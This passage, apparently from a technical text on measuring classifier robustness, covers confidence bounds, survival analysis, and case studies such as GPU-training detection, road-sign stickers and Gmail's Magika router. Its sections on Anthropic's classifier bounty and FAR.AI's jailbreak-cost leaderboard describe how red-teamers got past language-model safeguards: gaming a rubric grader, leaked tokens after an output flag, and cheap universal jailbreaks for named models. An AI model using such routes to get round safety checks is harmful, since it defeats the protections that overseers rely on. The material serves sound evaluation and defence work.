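Suppose now that a test finds no failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

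(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

| Test attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
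|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test doesn't justify assuming that it is. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, notes that verifying a model by its accuracy would take millions of samples even under the weakest rules for safety-critical systems. Repeating a test of that size after every software change is impractical.

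All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which may be false for both testers and attackers. If testers write 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, the prompts may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, in which case the upper bound is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%. For attackers, assuming independence can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. Suppose that one attack recipe in 1,000 works every time and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who picks one recipe at random and repeats it 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success. One who picks a recipe at random for each of 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success, and after a success can reuse that recipe with certainty or pass it on. Feedback raises the odds further, as in condition C. A test report should therefore state how many distinct methods,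 people and targets the attempts involved.

### Attack families held back from training

A classifier may also do well in a test because it was trained on the same attacks. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how much difference this makes. Their classifier detects whether a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computing, is training a model. It uses only physical readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. A regulator or cloud company could use it to enforce rules on large training runs, and a developer avoiding those rules would try to disguise the training.

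The classifier was right on 98.2% of all 1,404 runs. Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round, they designed new disguises that targeted the classifier's weaknesses, measured how many disguised runs it caught, and retrained it. This produced 20 families of disguise. To imitate an attacker with a new kind of disguise, they also trained versions of the classifier on all but one of the families developed so far, and tested each version on the omitted family. The table gives the share of disguised runs that the classifier caught, as a range across disguises.

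| Round | Before retraining | After retraining, disguise seen in training | After retraining, disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker has the round 4 classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The third column is 100% in every round, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will detect a disguise it hasn't seen. Rahman and Tajdari report average detection of 92.2% for left-out families, but detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families, and an attacker can choose the family detected least often.

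Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, especially when training runs on several chips. Their results support this for the disguises they tried, but the fifth round's range of 43–87% is less reassuring than it looks. That round contained only two families, so each result comes from a classifier that had seen one other attack of that type. The attacks exploited inside knowledge of the round 4 classifier, and nobody then attacked the round 5 classifier with the same knowledge. The researchers had also added features to the classifier in response to one of the disguises. Those features remained when they left that disguise out of the training data, so the left-out families were not entirely new to the defence. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds in which the attacker has the classifier, to find out whether such an attacker can always win.

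### Time to the first success

A test also measures how long each successful attack took. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death or an engine's breakdown. Here the event is the first successful attack.

The invented records at the start of this section already have the right form. The hazard is the chance that an invoice gets through in the next period, given that the classifier has blocked it so far. It rises from 10% to 58%. The survival function S(t) is the share still blocked after t periods, and it follows from the hazards h(1), h(2) and so on:

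S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

After four periods, this gives 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.44 × 0.42 ≈ 0.10. The five invoices that never got through are "censored", meaning we know only that they would have needed more than 200 tries. Leaving them out, or treating them as getting through on try 200, would make the classifier look weaker than it is.

The simplest model assumes a constant hazard λ, so that S(t) = e^(−λt) and the average time to failure is 1/λ. Independent tries at a fixed rate nearly fit this model. If the hazard were constant and 90% of the invoices got through within 200 tries, about 44% would get through within the first 50. In the records, only 10% did, because the invented red team was learning as it went.

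The hazard also changes during conversations in real tests. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested nine language models on questions the models had already answered correctly, using up to eight follow-up messages to press them to change their answers. An abrupt change between one message and the next sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer. A large total change over the conversation went with a lower hazard, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models adapt. Selection could produce the same pattern, because only conversations in which the model keeps answering correctly last long enough to accumulate many changes.

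Meyers uses survival analysis to compare classifiers. One version, the accelerated failure time model, assumes that each property of the classifier or the attack stretches or shrinks the time to failure T by some factor:

log T = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε.

Each x is a property such as the number of layers in the network, each β is the estimated effect of that property, and ε is random variation. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the time by e^β₁, so a β₁ of 0.69 about doubles it.

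In one paper of the thesis, Meyers and three co-authors fitted such models to tens of thousands of experiments. They tested ResNet image classifiers with between 18 and 152 layers on three standard image collections, under six attacks and with four simple defences. On average, the defences did no better than having none. Deeper networks survived somewhat longer, mostly because an attack has to run the network many times and each run takes longer on a larger network. An attacker with a faster computer would cancel out much of that advantage, which is a reason to record the number of tries as well as the time.

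The same paper proposes a ratio for rejecting weak models early:

C = training time per example ÷ expected time to a successful attack.

If C is far above 1, attacking costs much less than training, and Meyers et al. call the model broken. They conclude that all the tested ResNets fail this criterion, but elsewhere they write that every configuration met its bare minimum requirement, so the verdict is hard to interpret. The ratio also doesn't account for what a successful attack is worth, and a fraudster will spend more than the company spent on training if the invoice is large enough.

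### A bounty on safety classifiers

Anthropic ran one of the largest human tests of a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that screened requests to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's answers, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers learned from synthetic examples that a language model wrote according to a set of rules. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain.

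Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. It told them how the system was built, gave them ten target questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more. Real attackers seldom get such reliable feedback, because most lack the expertise to judge whether a technical answer is right.

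To judge whether the reports contained harmful answers, Sharma and colleagues had a version of the model without safety training answer the same questions. They used its answers to derive a rubric for each question, a list of key points that a detailed answer would contain. A language model scored each submitted answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the model without safety training.

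None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports. Only four reports passed the hardest question, while more than 30 passed the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

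Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they report it as more than 3,000 hours. They based the estimate on usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high. If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak were the same in every hour, finding none in 4,720 hours would give a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,600 hours, or about one per 1,100 hours at the low end of the interval. But the chance is unlikely to be constant, and the average active participant spent only about 26 hours on the task, so the result is much better evidence about many people working for a few days each than about one skilled person working for a year.

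The measurement could overstate or understate what attacks could achieve. Many of the highest-scoring reports earned rubric points by exploiting the grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe their answers were much less useful than the scores implied. But participants received payment as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

The prototype was also far too strict for practical use. Sharma and colleagues had set it to favour robustness, and it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A classifier that blocked everything would pass any jailbreak test, so the bounty result means little without this figure. They later built a less restrictive version with different rules. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of attacks from families they had kept out of its training data. The bounty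 participants never attacked this version.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the flag. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a successful defence. This case belongs in its own row on a failure map, with the delivery software in the position column.

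### The price of a jailbreak

While the bounty tested one system at great length, FAR.AI, an American non-profit research organisation, ran the same automated attacks against four language models and estimated what it would cost to break each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that combined known kinds of jailbreak into many attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

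| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The $58 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 worked across all the domains tested, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The figures for the two strongest models are censored, as in survival analysis, because FAR.AI stopped without finding a universal jailbreak. Its method would probably cost more than $14,000, but we don't know how much more. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that withstanding the test does not guarantee security.

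These are the costs of searching with FAR.AI's own toolkit. An attacker without one would first have to build something similar, which may cost far more than $58. An expert who learns from partial successes may spend much less than the toolkit costs to run, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because all four faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

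The cost of finding a jailbreak is also different from the cost of using it. If someone spends $58 finding a jailbreak and uses it 1,000 times, the search costs about six cents per use. A failure map should therefore list the money or attempts needed for the first success separately from those needed to repeat it. Condition C in the invoice map might need 200 uploads for the first success but only one for the next, if the same layout works again.

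FAR.AI's results should not be combined with those of the bounty. A complete success in Anthropic's bounty required all ten answers, whereas eight would have met FAR.AI's three-quarters rule. The bounty also measured hours of human effort, while FAR.AI measured the cost of an automated search. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Until there is one, a cost or success rate is useful only if reported with the definition of success, the budget and the attacker used in the test.

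## Why laboratory attack success is not operational risk

Operational risk is the harm that a company should expect once a classifier is in use. For one row of a failure map, a rough estimate is

expected loss per year = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success.

A laboratory test measures only the middle figure, the attack success rate, and usually for the classifier alone. The rest of the system can stop an attack that succeeds against the classifier, or turn a small error into a serious one. The other two figures depend on what attackers want and how else they could get it.

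### Road signs in a car's memory

Many new cars use a camera and a neural network to recognise road signs and show them to the driver. Several research groups had designed printed stickers that made such networks overlook a sign, but had tested the stickers mainly on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of these attacks on four production cars from leading brands.

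The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They computed the stickers on two openly available networks, put them on STOP signs and 25 mph signs, and drove each car past. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. Three attacks and two source networks gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

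The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the same car's STOP-sign function missed the sign in all three runs. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%. In the original papers, attacks transferred from one academic model to another 51.6% of the time on average.

Neither average describes any particular car. Four of the five functions resisted every sticker, while the fifth was fooled by two of the six tested on it. An attacker who can rent the car with that function for an afternoon will find out which two work and use one of them. One of the two came from the RP2 method, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%, so this car was easier to fool with it than the academic models had been. The FTE method had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had already fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

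Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the failures. None of the original groups had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. The copies succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the networks they were built for, close to or above the published rates.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a success rate as high as 63% (the 95% upper bound). Wang and colleagues think more runs would change little, because each drive towards the sign gives the car many chances to detect it. That is plausible for the conditions they tested, which were sunny afternoons on a car park roof at 5 mph. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the estimate counts all sales of five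 brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

Part of the explanation may be that most of the cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign every time. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

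This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to store it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose that the car has m such moments and that the attack works at each with probability q, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a sign = q^m,  chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − q)^m.

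If a car checks for signs at ten moments during an approach, and the outcomes are independent, a sticker that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it at all ten on only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. A fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once, and so enters the car's memory, on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of approaches.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the car sees the same sticker in the same light throughout. If the attack worked either at all ten moments or at none, the chances would be 90% for hiding and 10% for faking. In the road test, every combination of sticker and car either always worked or never did, which suggests that the match between the two mattered more than chance variation from moment to moment.

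A faster car also has fewer chances to detect the sign. A 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at the test speed of 5 mph, but less than four at a road speed of 30 mph. With one detection attempt per second, a sticker that defeats 90% of attempts would hide the sign throughout about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph. The slow test may therefore have understated the danger of hidden signs.

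Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success of the three attacks at normal speeds, this time on academic networks that the attacker knew fully:

| Attack | Share of video frames in which the sign is hidden | Estimated share of approaches in which it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

One weak stretch of road is enough to spoil a hiding attack. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The SIB team also designed fake signs. Counted by frames, their hiding attack looked about three times as effective as their fake signs, but with the memory included, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. A tester who counted frames would have ranked the two threats in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding on real cars, so it is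 still a prediction that fake signs are the greater danger.

The memory can't be the whole explanation, since the car without it also resisted every sticker and the car that failed had it. Wang and colleagues call the memory one potential major factor. They could not inspect the cars' software, so why the one car failed remains unknown.

### A file router in Gmail

In the road-sign study, the rest of the system probably made the attacks less effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the surrounding system made a model's weakness more serious.

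Gmail lacks the resources to run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment, so it checks files in stages. A fast scanner first looks for known malware. Software then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. One tool for identifying file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes from each of the start, middle and end of a file.

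Errors in Magika can weaken malware detection even though it only identifies file types. If it misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs, so the quality of the PDF scanner makes no difference. The invented invoice system depends on its language router in the same way.

Google had good reasons to use Magika, which was better than the older rules on ordinary files and let Google send 11% more files to specialised document scanners. Its developers had stated openly that they hadn't designed it to resist attacks. Google had also published the model with the same parameters Gmail used, so anyone could study an exact copy. An attacker with this full knowledge could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes.

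The 90% figure is the success rate against Magika alone. To test the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues, with Gmail's permission, sent a modified malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. To get past the other checks, they used a method that could stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. The test proves that this route existed, but it doesn't measure what share of malware could have used it.

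The obvious remedy was for Gmail to use a private model that differed from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways of making it different, against attackers who could train their own substitutes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain with different random numbers | Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time with one substitute, and more often with several |
| Use a different network design | Transfer became harder, but a varied set of substitutes restored much of the attackers' success |
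| Read different parts of the file | Attackers with many substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time |
| Adversarial training | The model resisted attacks up to the size used in training. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% after training on 10-byte attacks, and below 90% after training on 15-byte attacks |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private one's | This helped until attackers trained more substitutes in the same way |

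Gmail deployed another defence, which borrows from encryption. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. It uses a secret key and several rounds of replacing and mixing bytes. The defended router works as follows:

1. The software takes the usual 1,536 bytes from the file and cuts them into 96 blocks of 16.
2. It puts each block through a single round of AES with a secret key.
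3. A private version of Magika, trained on data scrambled with the same key, identifies the file type from the result.

Identical blocks scrambled with the same key always produce identical results, so some of the patterns that distinguish file types survive in scrambled form and the network can learn them. An attacker can train substitutes on data scrambled with other keys, but a change that fools those substitutes will usually have a different effect on the private model's input. More rounds of scrambling would hide the patterns from the private model too, and its accuracy dropped when Nasr and colleagues added rounds. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

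Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each with its own key. Even after changing 50 bytes, this attacker succeeded only 20% of the time.

The defence depends on the key and the private model's parameters staying secret. If they leak, the attacker has full knowledge again, and Google would have to choose a new key and train a new model. The defence was built to stop attacks from transferring, so someone who can submit a very large number of files to Gmail itself may still find one that works.

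The number of changed bytes is also a weak measure of an attacker's effort, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. A malicious file with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to an attacker as one with fewer changes if it still runs, and the router makes errors when enough bytes change, even at random. An attacker can also send ten different files, which would give an 89% chance of at least one success if the tries were independent. The goal was only to stop the router from being the easiest part of Gmail's defences to attack. The defence has clearly made the router harder to attack, but whether it met that goal depends on how hard the other parts are to attack, which the paper doesn't measure.

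### What real attackers do

Researchers disagree about how much attacks like these matter in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that most attackers use much simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They also looked at about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most were simply unlike anything in its training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks that phishers had relied on for decades.

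An attacker also has to get past a whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers stop attacks that depend on many attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which action led to a block, or even that a classifier was involved. This would hinder an attack that relies on a clear answer to every query.

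Apruzzese and colleagues also think researchers measure the wrong resources when they assess attacks. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial machine learning. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

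The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is weaker than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. A database of reported incidents can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and the phishing records leave out pages that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, and conclude that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can yet prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its source, so it adds no independent evidence. The case studies date from 2021 and 2022, and building an attack may take less labour now.

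Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not pay for a model hardened against attacks, because cheaper changes elsewhere would reduce the risk enough. A company can require a credit card before accepting inputs, add hand-written rules, retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working, or have people carefully check a random sample of the classifier's decisions.

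Their case studies come mainly from MITRE's catalogue. Five of the eight are especially relevant to evasion:

| Case | What happened | Remedy, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices | Register people in person and give them a cryptographic key |
| Cylance antivirus software | Researchers worked out from the product how to make malicious files look harmless | Harden the model |
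| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the model from information in processed emails and used it to evade the original | None in particular, because other parts of the filter still worked |
| Face recognition company | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Secure the data better, and also harden the model |
| Patterned sticker on a hat | Researchers prevented a face recognition model from identifying the wearer | Have a person crop out the sticker, or vary the threshold |

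The tax-office fraud is the only one of these cases in which criminals are known to have profited. It supports the argument for fixes outside the model, because a more robust face classifier would have been a poor substitute for a proper identity check. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, and several of the cases they kept are academic demonstrations, so we can't use their list to estimate how often attackers choose one method over another.

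Home users install Cylance's product on their own computers, so an attacker can take it apart and experiment without anyone noticing. Fixes outside the model, such as credit-card checks and query limits, can't prevent this. Raff and colleagues also recommend assessing the need for hardened models at banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models become part of other products. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their other defences.

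Nasr and colleagues accept that attacking the model is rarely the easiest option, but they present Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware to get past a specialised scanner is normally laborious, whereas changing a few bytes could keep the file from reaching that scanner. Raff and colleagues consider attacks with full knowledge of the model generally impractical, because anyone with that much access could probably do worse damage more easily. This reasoning doesn't apply to Magika, because Google had published the model and attackers didn't need to break in to get it.

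The case shows that a company can't assume its model is a difficult target. The company has to compare the difficulty of attacking the model with that of every other way in, and check again whenever it publishes something or adds a component. The case doesn't show that criminals ever used this route, since the attackers were researchers with Gmail's permission, several of them from Google. Nor does it fully support training a hardened model. Nasr and colleagues rejected adversarial training because it reduced accuracy too much, and chose a secret key instead.

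### What practitioners report

Most surveys measure preparedness, access or concern rather than how common attacks are. Early surveys found little preparedness. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

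Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning do occur in practice, but that respondents worried more about ordinary security problems, such as access control and stolen computing resources. When respondents dismissed an attack as irrelevant, it was often because the way they used the model made the attack infeasible. That can be a sound reason, but it may no longer hold if the system changes, as Gmail's did when Google added Magika.

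The later survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful for a failure map because it covers access. It compared 271 practitioners' answers to 43 questions with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack. All six were possible in some of the respondents' systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers could make more queries, or alter a larger share of the training data, than companies allow. Outsiders usually either could query a model and see its output or had no access to it.

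Some attacks need only a few queries, so a query limit lowers the risk without removing it. The invoice company should test with as many uploads as its website permits. If it permits 200, a realistic test allows 200 tries, even if most companies would allow far fewer.

The newest survey adds little on how often attacks happen. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, at least some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. With 12 people and several comparisons, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people's answers about how serious a threat is may depend on their training as much as on their systems. A company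 that wants to know how many attacks it faces will learn more from checking a random sample of its own traffic than from asking people.

### When a hardened model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues also support their advice with a break-even calculation. The printed algebra contains slips, including a missing factor in the simplified equation, so the derivation here starts again from their assumptions. Let

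- A be the accuracy of the ordinary model,
- z the accuracy that the company gives up by using the hardened model,
- p the share of all inputs that are attacks,
- c_n the cost of an ordinary error, and c_a the cost of an error caused by an attack.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its expected cost per input is therefore

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p.

The first term covers ordinary errors and the second covers attacks. The hardened model has an error rate of 1 − A + z, and their equation applies this rate to attacks as well as to ordinary inputs:

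c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Setting the two costs equal and cancelling the common terms leaves

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is what the company saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra ordinary errors. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p).

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the results in percentage points are:

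| Share of inputs that are attacks | Both errors cost the same | An attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 48 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.94 |

If both kinds of error cost the same and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Adversarial training on 10-byte attacks lowered Magika's accuracy by about two points, so by this standard it would not have been worthwhile. But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much, even a 47-point drop would be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues themselves say that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover an ordinary bad loan, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. So the formula doesn't justify a general recommendation against hardened models, because the result depends on p and the ratio of the costs, which many companies don't know.

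It is too simple to assume that attacks always succeed or that hardened models always withstand them. The stickers in the road-sign study worked in only 6.67% of combinations, and Raff and colleagues cite work in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Hardened models still fail more often under attack than on ordinary inputs. The adversarially trained image classifier that Athalye and colleagues tested was 47% accurate under attack.

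It is better to measure both success rates. If attacks succeed at a rate s₀ against the ordinary model and s₁ against the hardened one, the break-even point becomes

z = c_a·p(s₀ − s₁) / (c_n(1 − p)).

Suppose that hardening reduces attack success from 33% to 10%, and that 1% of inputs are attacks. The tolerable loss of accuracy is then 0.23 points if a successful attack is as harmful as an ordinary error, and 23 points if it is 100 times as harmful. Both figures are less than half of what the original assumptions gave. If the rest of the system already stops most attacks, s₀, the success rate before hardening, is low and hardening prevents fewer successful attacks.

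The company must also pay for the hardening. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, a successful attack costs $100, and hardening lowers accuracy by two percentage points. With the other figures as before, the company saves 100 × 0.01 × 0.23 = $0.23 per input on attacks and loses 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ $0.02 to additional ordinary errors. At 100,000 inputs a year, hardening saves money if it costs less than about $21,000 a year.

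Of these quantities, p is probably the hardest to estimate, but random checks can at least put an upper bound on it. If people examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attack, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.1%, provided they would have recognised one. That bound describes past traffic, and p may rise quickly once an attack starts to work and others hear about it.

### Pricing the invoice map

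The same reasoning can put the rows of a failure map in order of importance. Ranked by the share of fraud that gets through, the conditions in the invented invoice map come in the order C, B, A. Now suppose that the company estimates how often fraudsters try each one and how much it loses when they succeed:

| Condition | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
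|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor photographs | 500 | 20% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| B: rare language | 40 | 35% | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| C: guided resubmission | 5 | 90% | $20,000 | $90,000 |

For C, an attempt means a whole campaign of up to 200 uploads. Ranked by loss, the order is now A, C, B. Condition A has the lowest success rate, but it is so common that it causes the largest loss. Some harms cannot sensibly be priced. For language model jailbreaks, developers rate severity instead.

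The order of A and C is uncertain. A's confidence interval of about 15% to 26% corresponds to an expected loss of $75,000 to $130,000. The loss from C would rise to $108,000 with six campaigns a year instead of five, and the company is unlikely to know which number to expect. B stays last even at the top of its interval, where a 50% miss rate would cost $20,000. More testing of the classifier would narrow the range for A, but the company would learn more about C by searching its records for past campaigns.

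The largest loss also may not be the best one to repair first. If fraudsters can't get around it, the limit of 50 tries per invoice would save 5 × (90% − 10%) × $20,000 = $80,000 a year on C for very little money. Better handling of dark photographs might halve the miss rate for A, which would save $50,000 but probably cost much more. On these figures, the company should introduce the limit first.

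The savings could be smaller than the table implies, because fraudsters can change their methods. Suppose the company completely fixes the problem of poor photographs, and fraudsters then make half of the 500 attempts in the rare language instead. Those 250 attempts would cost 250 × 35% × $1,000 = $87,500, so the repair would save only $12,500 of the expected $100,000. Translation costs fraudsters little, so the company should consider repairing B at the same time, even though B looked like the least important row.

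## How known failures guide the choice of training data

New training data can repair a condition only if the model errs there because it has seen too few examples of the right kind. For each row of a failure map, developers can choose among five responses:

| Response | Suits a condition that | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more natural examples | occurs often enough to find | Slow, and fraud is rare |
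| Generate altered examples | software can imitate | The imitation may differ from real inputs |
| Give existing examples more weight | the data cover, but in small numbers | The model may memorise those few |
| Add harmless look-alikes | makes the model suspicious of honest inputs | Somebody has to label borderline cases correctly |
| Leave it to another defence | would persist however many examples the model saw | The other defence has its own costs |

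Giving examples more weight changes the sum that training tries to minimise. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and correct classes y₁, y₂ and so on, this sum is

w₁ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + w₂ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + …

Here ℓ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and each w is a weight, normally 1. Giving each of 30 invoices in a rare language a weight of 10 makes them count as much as 300, but adds no information.

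In the invented invoice map, the errors in condition A (poor photographs) arise in the text-recognition software, so the new data should be used to train that software. The company can darken and blur invoices whose text it already knows, and add real photographs from many phones. For condition B (a language rare in training), it should first find out whether the router or the classifier is at fault. If it is the classifier, the company can collect genuine invoices in that language and translate known frauds. Condition C (guided resubmission) requires the limit on tries, because a fraudster who receives replies will search for whatever errors remain after retraining. The company must keep the invoices it used to measure A and B out of training, or it can no longer use them to check whether the repair worked.

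### Training on attacks

Adversarial training generates altered examples that target the model's current weaknesses. It treats training as a contest between an attacker, who picks the worst permitted alteration of each input, and a developer, who adjusts the model:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ ∈ A(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ].

θ stands for the model's parameters and A(x) for the allowed set of altered inputs. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, use a standard version for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, in which each colour value runs from 0 to 255. One training step works as follows:

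1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For every colour value in each image, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, bring it back to 8 away.
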